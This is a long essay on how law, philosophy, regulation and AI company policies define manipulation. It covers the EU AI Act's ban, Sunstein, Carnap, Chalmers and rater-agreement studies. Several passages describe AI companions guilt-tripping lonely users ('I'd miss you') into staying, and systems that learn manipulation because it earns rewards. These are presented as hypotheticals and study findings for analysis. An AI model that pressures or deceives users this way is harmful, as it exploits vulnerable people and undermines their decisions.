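Courts can find undue influence without a threat or a lie. If someone makes a gift to a person she trusts, or a contract with him, and ordinary motives don't explain it, English courts presume that he influenced her improperly. He then has to show that she decided freely, usually by proving that she had independent advice. In *Allcard v Skinner* (1887), a woman had joined a religious sisterhood and given its superior almost everything she owned. The superior spent the money on the sisterhood's charitable work and kept nothing for herself. The Court of Appeal thought that the woman could have recovered what was left if she hadn't waited about six years after leaving to claim it.

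Fraud requires a false statement by someone who doesn't believe it, or doesn't care whether it is true, and who intends another person to act on it. In *Derry v Peek* (1889), a tram company had told investors that it had the right to use steam power, but it needed official consent, which it didn't get. The House of Lords held that the directors had not committed fraud, because they had honestly believed what they said.

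| | What the victim has to show | The influencer's state of mind | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duress | illegitimate pressure that helped to cause the contract and, for economic threats, no practicable alternative | he may sincerely want only what he thinks is his | the victim can cancel the contract |
| Undue influence | trust in the influencer, and a transaction that needs explaining | may be innocent | the victim can cancel the contract or recover the gift |
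| Fraud | a false statement that she relied on | he knew it was false or didn't care | the victim can cancel the contract and claim damages |

Philosophers disagree about whether to define manipulation by the influencer's beliefs or by the target's situation, but courts use both approaches for different purposes. A speaker may have to pay damages for fraud, which depends on what he believed. Undue influence depends mostly on the target's position, and courts usually only undo the transaction. This division seems sensible, since making someone pay for a wrong needs more justification than making him give back what he received.

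Suppose Irving gets Tonya to sell him her car for £1,000 less than it is worth. If he lied about a fault in the engine, she can claim fraud. If he nagged her for a fortnight or threatened to sulk, she probably has no claim, although most people would say he manipulated her.

Even serious pressure may not be enough for a court to set aside a contract. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court considered the case of a small travel agency that depended on selling tickets for Pakistan International Airlines. The airline cut the agency's supply of tickets and offered a new contract on condition that the agency gave up its claims for unpaid commission. The agency could hardly have stayed in business if it refused. But the court upheld the contract, because the airline was entitled to cut the supply and genuinely believed that it owed nothing.

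### The action for seduction

English law once had a civil action for seduction, but the seduced woman couldn't bring it because she had consented. Her father or employer could sue instead, if he showed that he had lost her services, typically because she was pregnant. Courts accepted services as slight as making tea. The wrong was therefore similar to luring away another man's apprentice, which Older Scots also called seducing.

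Some American states later allowed women to sue for seduction in their own names. From the 1930s, many states abolished the action along with other lawsuits over love affairs, partly because people were blackmailing others with the threat of a scandalous trial. Parliament abolished the English action in 1970.

The legal action for seduction had precise conditions, but they had little to do with seduction as a kind of influence. A man who had falsely promised marriage and a man the woman simply loved could both be liable to her father. A legal term can be easier to apply than the ordinary word without identifying what was wrong with the influence.

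### Steering home buyers and borrowers

American rules against steering work better, although an agent can break them without lying or threatening anyone. Under the Fair Housing Act of 1968 and its regulations, an estate agent may not steer people towards or away from a neighbourhood because of their race, religion or certain other characteristics. Suppose an agent shows a Black couple five houses in mostly Black districts, and shows a white couple with the same budget five houses in mostly white ones. If she chose the houses because of the couples' race, she has broken the rules, even if she described all ten accurately and neither couple noticed anything wrong.

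Investigators can detect this by sending the agent pairs of testers who have similar finances but differ in race, and comparing the houses she shows them. This is much easier than finding out what she was thinking. The test resembles the experiment with simulated users that could show whether a feed is steering people.

Another federal rule, in Regulation Z, bars a mortgage broker from steering a borrower to a loan because it pays the broker more than another loan she could have offered, unless the loan is in the borrower's interest. A broker might have two 30-year loans of $300,000 to offer, identical except that one charges 6% interest and pays her $2,000, while the other charges 6.5% and pays her $4,000. The second costs the borrower about $98 more a month. If she recommends it for the sake of the extra $2,000, she breaks the rule even if everything she says about it is true.

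She can protect herself by showing the borrower suitable loans from several lenders, including those with the lowest interest rate, the lowest rate without specified risky features, and the lowest upfront fees. The rule's baseline is therefore the other loans she could have offered.

These rules are workable but narrow because they cover a particular decision and a particular forbidden reason. An agent who steers all her clients towards expensive houses to increase her commission doesn't violate the rule about race, though other duties to her clients may apply.

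### The European ban on manipulative AI

The European Union's AI Act has a much broader ban, which covers decisions of any kind. The EU AI Act's *Chapter II* contains the text, in Article 5(1)(a). The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* (2025) divide it into four conditions, all of which must be met:

1. Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
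2. The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise wouldn't have.
4. This causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The techniques, the distortion and the harm also have to be causally connected.

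#### Techniques

The Act doesn't define any of the three kinds of technique. Zhong et al. (2024), in *Regulating AI*, proposed definitions for all three and revisions to strengthen the Article's protection. The Commission's February 2025 guidelines describe subliminal techniques as ones that work without the person being aware of the influence, how it works or its effects. Their examples include images that flash past too quickly to see and, less obviously, drawing people's attention to one thing so that they miss another.

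Purposefully manipulative techniques "are designed or objectively aim" to influence people in a way that undermines their autonomy, typically by exploiting biases or vulnerabilities. They include techniques that people notice but can't resist, so the ban doesn't define manipulation as hidden influence. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information with the aim or effect of deceiving people.

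Under the guidelines, a system can be "purposefully" manipulative even if nobody had that purpose. The ban can apply to a system that learned to manipulate people from its training data, or because manipulation earned it rewards. It doesn't apply if the manipulation is incidental and the provider has taken suitable precautions. Nor does it apply to a chatbot's accidental falsehoods, if the company has warned users about them and nobody uses the chatbot in a sensitive area such as health or elections. This is close to the view that manipulation by a machine depends on its designers' carelessness. The photo-sharing company couldn't defend itself just by saying that nobody had read its message about worried friends.

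#### Distortion and harm

The third condition requires a substantial effect on behaviour. Authorities normally judge this by considering an average member of the group the system affects, but they can consider a particular person if the manipulation is personalised. They only need to prove that the system is likely to change someone's behaviour, not that it has already done so.

One of the European Commission's examples is a well-being chatbot meant to steer users towards a healthy lifestyle. The ban applies if the chatbot exploits some users' vulnerabilities to get them to exercise without rest or water, and they can reasonably be expected to do so and suffer serious harm such as a heart attack. The provider need not have intended any of this.

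Harm can be physical, psychological or financial. Whether it is significant depends on things like its severity, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are and whether it is reversible. Bruises normally don't count as significant harm. The guidelines also consider whether the provider could reasonably have foreseen the harm and what it did to prevent it.

This threshold excludes a good deal of manipulation. For example, the guidelines place a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to get people to stop smoking outside the ban, because the discomfort of quitting is temporary and the benefits outweigh it. The chatbot still influences people by means they can't detect, so on the hidden-influence definition it manipulates them. The Act leaves such cases to other laws. EU consumer law, for example, has no threshold of significant harm, but it covers only commercial practices.

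#### Lawful persuasion

The guidelines contrast manipulation with lawful persuasion, which the ban doesn't affect. Manipulation is usually covert and often exploits psychological weaknesses. Persuasion is transparent about the system's objectives, gives accurate and relevant information, and helps people judge it for themselves. It may appeal to emotions as well as reason, so it is broader than the philosophers' rational persuasion.

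Consent matters too. Under the guidelines, a program that uses subliminal techniques to teach a language is not manipulative if it is open about this and the learner freely agrees. That seems right, and it shows that whether using a technique is manipulation depends on more than its effect on the mind.

Other parts of the contrast are weaker. The guidelines say that persuasion aligns the interests of both parties, whereas manipulation often benefits the manipulator at the target's expense. But an honest charity canvasser can persuade people to donate money that brings the donors no benefit. The guidelines also treat compliance with data protection law as a sign that a practice is lawful persuasion, but a company could handle everyone's data correctly and still send them misleading messages.

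The official texts don't distinguish between the words either. The European Commission's *Recital 29*, part of the Act's introductory text, describes manipulative techniques that "persuade" people to do unwanted things or "deceive them by nudging them" into decisions. Manipulation here includes persuading, and nudging is a way of deceiving. This looser wording probably matters little, because the ban depends on the four conditions. But it won't help a company work out whether its chatbot is persuading people lawfully.

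### A companion app under the ban

Suppose a companion app on the European market answers users who say goodbye with "Please don't leave, I need you!", one of the replies that De Freitas and colleagues tested. The first condition is plainly satisfied. The message isn't subliminal, because users can see it, but it could be purposefully manipulative, because it plays on their feelings to keep them talking. It is arguably also deceptive if the app has no needs.

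The third and fourth conditions depend on the user. In the experiment, this message kept people less than half a minute longer than a neutral goodbye did. Someone who stays an extra half-minute has hardly lost the ability to make an informed decision and has come to no harm. If all users were like that, the ban wouldn't apply.

Suppose some lonely users answer the message every night and stay on the app until three in the morning. After several months they depend on it emotionally, and one loses his job because he can't stay awake at work. The app now resembles an example in the guidelines, a companion that makes users dependent through emotional cues and may cause serious psychological harm. Under the guidelines, the ban doesn't cover a companion that is appealing and keeps people engaged but isn't likely to cause unhealthy attachment.

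If the company's own records showed many people talking until 3 a.m. every night, it would be hard to believe a claim that it couldn't foresee what would happen to a few unusual users. The company also couldn't defend itself by saying that loneliness is common. The guidelines exclude loneliness from the separate ban on exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation, but say that Article 5(1)(a) may cover its exploitation.

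So the same message can be legal in one app and illegal in another. That is normal in a safety law, though it would be odd in a definition of manipulation. The Act regulates systems that are likely to hurt people, and the message is only part of the system.

### Amendments and enforcement up to December 2026

A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Under the guidelines, the prohibitions should be read narrowly, partly because the fines are so high, so a severe penalty can reduce how much manipulation a law covers.

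William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains that the EU amended Article 5 in 2026 to also prohibit, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or sexual or intimate images of real people without their consent. The prohibition applies even if producing such material is not the system's purpose, as long as it is a foreseeable and reproducible outcome and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. The new bans should be easier to apply than the existing one on manipulation, because nobody has to show that the system impaired anyone's decision or caused significant harm.

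Enforcement has also focused on matters other than manipulation. The Commission's AI Office sent the first formal requests for information under the EU AI Act on 29 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. They covered the safety and security of general-purpose models, copyright and training data. In December the Commission published draft guidelines on the new bans and invited comments until 8 January 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). There seems to have been no published decision applying the manipulation ban by then, so it is unclear how authorities will interpret "appreciably impairing".

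### Sunstein's right not to be manipulated

Cass Sunstein thinks people should have a right not to be manipulated. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his 2025 book works out what such a right would mean for AI, deepfakes, nudges, social pressure and sludge.

Sunstein doesn't think a right not to be manipulated has to wait for a perfect definition of manipulation. His *Manipulation* (2025) offers two quite different accounts and says there are others. He doubts that any one definition will cover everything, and intends his own to capture "a set of important cases" and help explain why manipulation is presumptively wrong. He compares defining the word to interpretation as the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin understood it, which involves making the best sense of a practice and not just reporting how people talk, so a definition can succeed without matching everyone's intuitions.

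One of his examples of manipulation is a hotel that advertises rooms for "just $200 a night" and doesn't mention compulsory fees of $90. A few pages later, he gives an airline ticket advertised for "just $199" with hidden fees as an example of deception. The two advertisements are almost the same, so the line between manipulation and deception is unclear even within the chapter. But both customers have much the same complaint, and a rule about prices can protect them whichever word is right.

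In an earlier article, *Manipulation as Theft*, Sunstein argued that a general legal right would risk being too vague and too broad. He recommended that lawmakers start by prohibiting particular practices. American regulators have done this with hidden hotel fees through a Federal Trade Commission rule that, since May 2025, has required hotels to include mandatory fees in their advertised prices.

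The moral right not to be manipulated can reach further than the law. Another of Sunstein's examples is a father who tries to get his adult son to visit by mentioning how hard it was to raise a child and how little time he may have left. The son could reasonably complain of manipulation, but hardly anyone would want a court to hear the complaint. An approximate definition of manipulation is good enough for their argument, but much less suitable for a law that can impose a €35 million fine, because people need to know in advance what they may not do.

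### What AI companies prohibit or measure

AI companies have also written rules about manipulation, but some concern what a model could do and others how it should behave.

#### Google's capability threshold

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets capability levels at which a model could pose a risk of severe harm unless the company takes precautions. A model reaches the level for harmful manipulation if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in certain high-stakes contexts, and this would reasonably result in severe harm beyond what would occur in a world without generative AI. The company introduced the level in September 2025 and still calls it exploratory.

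The framework doesn't define "manipulative", so the test seems to depend mainly on how much the model can change people and how much harm could result. An honest but extraordinarily convincing model might come close to meeting it. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) understandably describes the level as a category for "persuasiveness". Google DeepMind (2026) links the level to the study by Akbulut and colleagues, whose measure of efficacy also covered persuasion in general.

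The level covers only misuse, meaning that somebody uses the model to cause harm. It would cover a model that could help a government deceive voters on a large scale, but not a companion app that guilt-trips users without anyone having planned it, though the European ban might. The level also requires severe harm. In April 2026, Google added lower levels for "significant" harm in some other areas, but not for manipulation.

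#### OpenAI's two documents

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, originally had a category for persuasion. In the first version, from December 2023, a model was rated medium risk if it was about as persuasive as typical human writing, and critical risk if it could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. The ratings depended on how persuasive a model was, regardless of the methods it used.

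OpenAI removed the persuasion category from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Under the revised framework, a model doesn't reach a threshold just by arguing better than champion debaters.

The Model Spec, which contains the rules for model behaviour, tells the assistant not to steer users in pursuit of its own agenda, and mentions psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts and selective emphasis as ways of doing so. It therefore treats "steering" as something to avoid, although the word is neutral in most other contexts. The Spec also allows the assistant to write general political arguments, but not messages designed to exploit the characteristics of a particular person or group.

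A rule about the assistant's own agenda applies to a chatbot that hides evidence to promote its own opinions. It fits the hypothetical insurer's chatbot less well, because the goal of selling insurance is the insurer's. Other parts of the Spec, such as its honesty rules, have to cover that case.

#### Anthropic's constitution for Claude

Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, describes how the company wants its model Claude to behave. It says Claude should influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence, sound arguments, and appeals to emotion or self-interest that are accurate and relevant, and should not exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. It adds that something has probably gone wrong if Claude would be uncomfortable telling someone how it is influencing them, or expects them to be upset on finding out.

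Under the constitution, Claude also should not create false impressions through technically true statements, a rule that would cover the paltering property buyers. Companies that build products with Claude may not tell it to manipulate users against their interests, for example through false urgency. The warning sign works less well for open pressure such as nagging, because there is nothing hidden to disclose. Only the rule about exploiting weaknesses could count against a chatbot that nags.

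The honesty rules apply to Claude's own sincere statements. If a user wants help writing a letter to make his sister feel guilty, Claude has to decide on other grounds, mainly the harm the letter might do.

| Document | Test | Conduct it catches | Conduct it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's framework | could the model change beliefs and behaviour enough to add severe harm through misuse? | large-scale political deception by somebody using the model | unplanned guilt trips and less severe harm |
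| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | none specifically for persuasion | persuasion only if it contributes to another tracked risk | exceptional persuasive power by itself |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | is the assistant pursuing its own agenda, or exploiting the traits of a political target? | hiding facts to change a user's opinions | under the agenda rule, a sales aim that comes from the company using the model |
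| Anthropic's constitution | does Claude use legitimate means that it would be willing to disclose? | paltering, false urgency and exploiting biases | under the honesty rules, helping a user to manipulate someone else |

The last two documents set rules for how a model should behave, which isn't evidence that it does. Google's threshold concerns what a model is capable of, and a model capable of manipulating millions of people might never do it. A company could apply both kinds of rule to the same model. But if it announced only that the model was below its manipulation threshold, users would learn almost nothing about whether the model will try to make them feel guilty for logging off.

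## Proposals for more precise terms

A company that says its model is below a manipulation threshold could avoid misleading people by defining "manipulation" precisely, inventing a different word, or describing what the model does. It could also keep the ordinary word and accept that people will argue about it. Each option has defenders and suits some purposes better than others.

### Giving an old word a technical meaning

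The philosopher Rudolf Carnap used "explication" for the replacement of an inexact concept with a more exact one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, the first step is to decide which use of the word needs replacing. Alfred Tarski, for example, defined "true" as it applies to sentences and left "true friend" alone. Carnap then had four tests for the replacement, all of them matters of degree:

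- Exactness: are the rules for using the new concept clearer?
- Similarity: does it preserve the uses of the old concept that matter for the purpose?
- Fruitfulness: does it help people to state general laws or connect the subject with established theories?
- Simplicity: is it the simplest of the candidates that do equally well on the other tests?

A replacement term can differ considerably in meaning from the old one if it is fruitful enough to make up for the difference. For example, people used to count whales as fish, but biologists found it more useful to classify them separately.

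Suppose the researcher who studied the insurer's chatbot stipulates that "manipulation" means concealing the instructions the chatbot is following. Her definition is simple and fairly exact, since she can compare the instructions with the transcript. It may also be fruitful, because it lets her ask whether disclosing a chatbot's goal weakens its influence. But it does poorly on similarity, because it excludes the 12 customers whom the chatbot openly nagged.

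Carnap thought a concept could have more than one correct replacement, so the researcher could define a second term for nagging. Carnap did something similar with "confirm", which scientists use to mean either "make more likely" or "make likely". Suppose a positive test raises the chance that a patient has a rare disease from 1% to 10%. The test confirms the disease only in the first sense. Confusing the two senses had led to a paradox in which every statement seemed to confirm every other, and separating them removed it. It might also help to split "manipulation" into separate terms for acting manipulatively and for being manipulated.

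Peter Strawson objected that explication doesn't solve a philosophical problem but can only "change the subject". Carnap replied that many such problems exist only because ordinary language is imprecise, so it is no loss if they disappear. His reply seems right about the paradox of confirmation. It is less convincing when a woman says that her brother manipulated her with a guilt trip, because he can't answer her complaint by pointing out that he did it openly and that a researcher has defined manipulation as covert.

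"Manipulation" is also harder to redefine than "fish" or "confirm" because it implies blame. If the researcher reports a manipulation rate of 43%, a newspaper will probably say that the chatbot manipulates nearly half its customers, and readers will think of lies and mind games. Few will learn that 25 of the 43 customers received accurate reasons and no pressure. The insurer could also take advantage of the word's ordinary meaning by defining it very narrowly and announcing a rate of zero, which readers would take to mean that the chatbot had done nothing wrong. "Undisclosed-goal rate" would be a clumsier name for the researcher's figure, but readers wouldn't mistake it for a moral judgment.

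### Inventing a new word

Coining a new word avoids the associations of old ones. The legal scholar Karen Yeung introduced "hypernudge" in 2017 for nudges that use large amounts of data and keep adjusting to the people they influence. A cafeteria that puts fruit at eye level nudges every customer the same way. To hypernudge them, it would have to rearrange the shelves for each customer at every visit, based on what that customer and thousands of others had taken before.

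"Hypernudge" distinguishes an arrangement that learns from a fixed one, which neither "nudge" nor "manipulation" does. The distinction is useful because one inspection may be enough for a regulator to assess a fixed shelf, but not one that changes for every customer. The term applies whether or not the customer knows about the rearranging, and regardless of whose interests it serves. The prefix also suggests that these nudges are especially powerful. Yeung argues that they are, but this should be tested in each case, because a system can collect a great deal of data without influencing anyone much.

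The philosopher Luciano Floridi proposed "hypersuasion" in 2024 for the more powerful persuasion that AI makes possible by using data about individuals to tailor content to them on a huge scale. The word specifies a new kind of influencer and a new scale, but not a new method, since hypersuasion could work through good reasons, lies or flattery.

The term may also combine personalisation with the volume of text, which are better kept apart. Hackenburg and colleagues found that personalisation added very little to an AI's influence, and that the AI's main advantage over people seemed to come from writing so much so quickly. If those results hold more widely, a term that separated the two would be more fruitful in Carnap's sense.

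"Sludge" seems the most successful of these coinages. It describes, for example, a gym that lets people join online but makes them cancel by letter. The gym leaves every option open and doesn't threaten, deceive or tempt anyone, but it makes cancelling tedious. "Obstruction" and "red tape" are close in meaning, but people rarely use "obstruction" for small inconveniences, and "red tape" doesn't suggest that anyone benefits from the delay. Sludge is also easy to measure, for instance by comparing the minutes it takes to join and to leave.

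The meaning of "sludge" has already begun to vary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy restricts it to deliberate efforts to discourage people. Sunstein has described it as excessive or unjustified friction, which includes a badly designed tax form that nobody meant to be difficult. His definition is also partly moral, because people have to decide how much friction is justified before they can call anything sludge.

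### A name that changed what people could report

The best argument for inventing words comes from the history of the term "sexual harassment". In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker retells the story of Carmita Wood, a Cornell University employee who was repeatedly groped by a professor in her department. She asked for a transfer, didn't get one, and eventually left. When she applied for unemployment benefit, she had to explain why she had left. She had no name for what had happened and was ashamed to describe it, so she said that her reasons were personal, and the authorities turned her down.

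In 1975, Wood and a group of other women planned a public meeting about such experiences and needed a term for the posters. They considered "sexual intimidation", "sexual coercion" and "sexual exploitation on the job", but wanted a phrase that would cover many kinds of persistent behaviour, some of them subtle, and somebody suggested "sexual harassment".

Fricker calls Wood's earlier situation a *hermeneutical injustice*, meaning that a gap in a society's shared concepts puts some people at an unfair disadvantage in understanding their own experience or explaining it to others. The professor lacked the concept too, but this did not harm him. Wood evidently knew that something was wrong, since she had asked for a transfer, but she lacked a description that an official would recognise as a good reason for leaving.

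The phrase that helped her, "sexual harassment", was not especially precise. It grouped many different acts together and implied blame, as "harassment" already did. "Sexual coercion" would have left out behaviour that involved no threat. Courts and employers also had to take up the new phrase, and the US Supreme Court didn't recognise a hostile working environment as a form of sex discrimination until 1986.

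One test of a new word about influence is whether people would use it to describe what is being done to them. "Hypernudge" helps researchers describe a system, but a customer whose feed keeps changing to hold her attention is unlikely to complain that it hypernudged her. "Guilt trip" and "gaslighting" do much better on this test because people can use them about their own partners or phones.

### Dropping the word

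Some disagreements about manipulation may be only about the word. The philosopher David Chalmers's *Verbal Disputes* begins with an example from William James, in which a man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the trunk stays between them. Whether the man goes round the squirrel depends on whether "go round" means being north, east, south and then west of it, which he does, or being in front of it, beside it and then behind it, which he doesn't. Once people separate the two meanings, they have nothing left to argue about.

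Chalmers calls a dispute verbal if it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what a word means. His method for detecting such disputes has three steps:

1. Stop using the word, and stop using its obvious synonyms.
2. Look for a claim in the remaining vocabulary that the parties still disagree about, and that forms part of the original dispute.
3. If there is such a claim, argue about that. If there isn't, the dispute was probably verbal.

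For questions such as "What is manipulation?", he recommends a version he calls the subscript gambit. If one person says that manipulation is hidden influence and another says that it is pressure short of coercion, they call these manipulation₁ and manipulation₂. Both can then accept that a teenager's open nagging is manipulation₂ but not manipulation₁. They may still disagree about whether manipulation₂ is wrong, which is a more interesting question.

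The method can miss real disagreements. If a language had only one moral word, for example, banning that word would leave people unable to state their moral disagreements. Chalmers thinks such cases are rare in English and arise only for especially basic concepts. "Wrong" may express such a concept, but "manipulation" probably does not.

*Chalmers's Subscript Gambit, the Importance of Topics, and Lack of Control* accepts that the method is helpful but objects that it assumes we control what our words mean. This seems a minor problem for two people in a conversation, who can agree to use "manipulation₁" as they like, but it is a serious one for a company that prints the term in a public report, because most readers will ignore the subscript.

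#### Asking what prompted the charge

Anne Barnhill's 2022 chapter in Jongepier and Klenk's *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* gives similar advice about political influence. When someone calls an online campaign manipulative, she suggests first identifying the feature that prompted the charge, such as a false claim, a hidden sponsor or an appeal to an irrational fear. She then asks whether influence with that feature is a problem, given the relationship between the campaign and the voter.

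One of her examples shows why applying a definition may add little. In 2012, Barack Obama's campaign contacted possible supporters about his positions on the issues they cared about most. Suppose all its messages were true. Faden and Beauchamp's account of psychological manipulation doesn't cover them, because they improved people's understanding. On Noggle's 1996 account, whether they were manipulative depends on how broadly informed a voter should ideally be. Once people have decided how much voters should know about a candidate, they have probably answered the question that worried them, and it hardly matters whether they call the campaign manipulative.

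Barnhill also warns that a strict definition of manipulation can leave out some bad influence. If manipulation has to be covert, an advertisement that openly stirs up racist fear doesn't count. Someone investigating only manipulation would then drop the case, even though a journalist who called the advertisement manipulative would be pointing to a real problem and only using the word differently from philosophers.

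According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sophie Gibert argues that when manipulation is wrong, its wrongness is "nothing over and above the wrong of infringing other rights". On this view, Iago wrongs Othello by deceiving him and destroying his marriage, and manipulating him is not a further wrong. We could then judge whether an influence is wrong by looking for a right it infringes, without first defining manipulation.

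Finding a suitable right in every case is difficult. When Irving nags Tonya or makes her feel guilty about a harmless preference, he doesn't lie to her, threaten her or take anything of hers. Gibert could say that Irving does nothing wrong, which many people would reject, or that Tonya has a right not to be made to feel guilty without cause. But according to the encyclopedia, the theory would be ad hoc if its defenders had no independent reason to believe in the rights it relied on.

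Massimo Renzo, who has criticised Gibert's view, thinks manipulation does involve a wrong of its own. A manipulator uses the target's ability to decide and act for herself to serve his own ends. This applies even when Irving manipulates Tonya to keep her from returning to an abusive partner. Her safety is his end as well as hers, but he imposes it on her when she should be free to decide whether and how to pursue it. Renzo's explanation covers guilt trips without requiring a special right against them. But an adviser also relies on his client's ability to decide, so Renzo must still separate manipulation from honest advice, and he needs a definition more than Gibert does.

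### A chatbot and a cancelled dinner

Suppose Nadia, who is lonely, has arranged dinner with two former colleagues and tells a companion app that she is nervous. The app answers, "You always come home from these evenings feeling worse. Stay in with me, I'd miss you." She cancels the dinner and talks to the app until midnight.

A psychologist reads the conversation and says the app manipulated Nadia. The company's product manager disagrees, because Nadia could see exactly what the app was asking and nobody at the company had planned the message. The table describes the case by the seven features, without using the word "manipulated".

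| Feature | What both can accept | What they may still dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Removes options | Nadia could still have gone to the dinner | whether her colleagues will invite her again |
| Applies pressure | "I'd miss you" makes going out feel like letting the app down | how much this affected her |
| Accurate information | she had told the app about three earlier evenings, and one went well, so "always" is false | whether a chatbot can miss anyone |
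| Target's awareness | she knew that the app was asking her to stay, but not that its training rewards long conversations | whether she would have acted differently if she had known |
| Works through reasons | the two bad evenings are relevant to her decision, and the app's feelings have no bearing on whether she would enjoy the dinner | which of these moved her |
| Intended | nobody wrote or approved the message | whether the company should have foreseen it |
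| Interests served | the company earns more when she stays | whether a quiet evening did her any good |

The psychologist and the manager no longer need to argue about whether manipulation must be hidden, because they agree that the message was visible and the commercial incentive wasn't. They also don't need to argue about whether manipulation requires intention, because they agree on how the message came about.

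Nadia was already nervous, so she might have cancelled anyway. The company could find out how often such messages matter by giving some users a neutral reply and comparing how many in each group keep their plans, but this wouldn't show what Nadia would have done.

They may also still disagree about morality. The manager may think that an adult is responsible for her own evenings, and the psychologist that a company shouldn't profit from encouraging lonely people to stay at home. They could make progress by imagining that a friend had sent Nadia the same message. If the psychologist minds it less from a friend, she probably objects to the company's interest or to the pretence that the app would miss Nadia. If she minds it just as much, she more likely objects to the exaggeration or the guilt.

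To test Gibert's view, suppose the app had replaced its exaggeration with the accurate statement "Two of your last three evenings went badly" and had left out the part about missing her. It would no longer have infringed any right not to be deceived. The psychologist might still object that the app had picked the facts most likely to keep Nadia at home, and it isn't obvious which right that choice would infringe.

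The table describes only Nadia, so it also leaves out the combined effect of influencing many people. Barnhill argues that people who complain about online manipulation are often worried about its combined effect on elections or public opinion, as well as its effect on individuals. If 100,000 users each cancelled one dinner a month, their friends would see less of them and might stop inviting them.

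### Do people agree more about named techniques?

If describing features reduces disagreement, people should agree more about whether a conversation contains a particular technique than about whether it is manipulative. Datasets for detecting manipulation provide some evidence, because several raters label the same conversations.

Researchers usually report agreement between raters as kappa or alpha, which are 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Raw percentages can be misleading when a label is rare. Suppose two raters each mark five of 100 messages as guilt trips, with only one message in common. They agree on 92 messages, including 91 that neither marked, but kappa is only 0.16. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025) had the same problem with one cue. Raters agreed 95.57% of the time on whether a chatbot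 explicitly referred to its relationship with the user, but alpha was 0.101.

*MentalManip* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) had students label 4,000 dialogues from film scripts, first for whether each contained manipulation and then for which of 11 techniques it used. *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025) asked students similar questions about conversations. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), trained raters scored how manipulative a chatbot had been. In *What People Choose Not to Say* (2026), raters sorted examples into specific kinds of information manipulation.

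| Study | What people judged | Raters for each item | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | whether a dialogue contains manipulation | 3 | kappa 0.596 |
| *SELF-PERCEPT* | manipulation in a conversation | 5 | kappa 0.429 |
| *The Hidden Puppet Master* | how manipulative a conversation is, from 1 to 5 | 2 | alpha 0.61 |
| *What People Choose Not to Say* | the specific kind of information manipulation | 2 | kappa 0.782 |

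The highest figure is for the finest labels, but it may have other explanations. These raters had a file of evidence about each example, whereas someone reading a film dialogue often has to guess what a character knows. The researchers had already discarded examples that failed their checks for evidence and consistent labels, which probably removed some of the hardest ones.

The film dialogues suggest the opposite. Wang and colleagues labeled a dialogue with a technique only if at least two of the three raters had chosen it. Their published totals imply that at least 13% of the dialogues that all three raters called manipulative ended up with no technique label. The raters either disagreed about which technique was used or couldn't decide.

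Agreement also seems to depend on the technique. Raters for *SELF-PERCEPT* found anger and shaming fairly straightforward, but had trouble with accusation, denial and feigned innocence. A rater can usually recognise shaming from the words alone, but she can't tell whether somebody is feigning innocence without knowing whether he did what he is accused of.

Asking raters to score the degree of manipulation doesn't avoid these difficulties. The two raters for *The Hidden Puppet Master* gave the same score to only six of 17 conversations, although their scores were often close enough for a moderate alpha. For *CogManip* (2026), people gave total scores to 1,680 dialogues. Some used a range from 0 to 120 and others a much narrower one, so the researchers had to rescale each person's scores before comparing them with an AI judge's. The correlation was then 0.459, which they describe as strong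 evidence of consistency. It is clearly better than chance, but one set of scores would account for only about a fifth of the variation in the other.

Comparing answers side by side may be even harder. In *But what is your honest answer?* (2025), people ranked answers by how manipulative they were, and agreement between raters (alpha) was no higher than 0.23, even after the researchers left out four ambiguous categories.

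These studies used different materials, raters and statistics, so they can't show how much it helps to use finer labels. A better test would give two groups the same conversations, then ask one group whether each conversation is manipulative and ask the other the seven questions. The existing results suggest that the second group would agree well about accuracy if it had the facts, and much less well about intention. So precise terms would help most where raters can check the answer, and may not help at all where they define something nobody can observe.

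### Keeping the vague word

The dialogues in which people didn't agree on a technique also support keeping "manipulation" as it is. If three people can see that a conversation is manipulative but can't agree on how, requiring them to name the technique would lose their warning. Barnhill treats the word roughly as a sign that something may be wrong and that somebody should look more closely.

The vagueness of "manipulation" also lets the word cover tactics that no one has listed. If a model misleads someone with true statements, she can still say that it manipulated her. If manipulation is a cluster concept, no list of tactics will be complete. Sunstein thinks an approximate definition is enough even for a legal right against certain forms of manipulation.

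Words that express blame are useful too. Chalmers accepts that arguments about words such as "torture" can matter a great deal, because calling an act torture changes how a community regards it. Separating the word's senses won't settle which acts people ought to condemn by that name. The same applies to milder words such as "manipulation". If a company's report called its guilt trips "emotionally salient retention messages", the description would be accurate but would make them sound much less objectionable. People can call such messages "manipulation" to object to them without adopting a moralised definition, since listeners will hear the criticism anyway.

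However, a word that condemns a method of influence can unfairly make the behaviour of people with little power look worse than that of people who can give orders. Len Bowers, a professor of psychiatric nursing, suggests that manipulative behaviour by prisoners may be a normal response to losing their freedom and a quiet form of resistance. Children often manipulate adults because they have few other ways of getting what they want.

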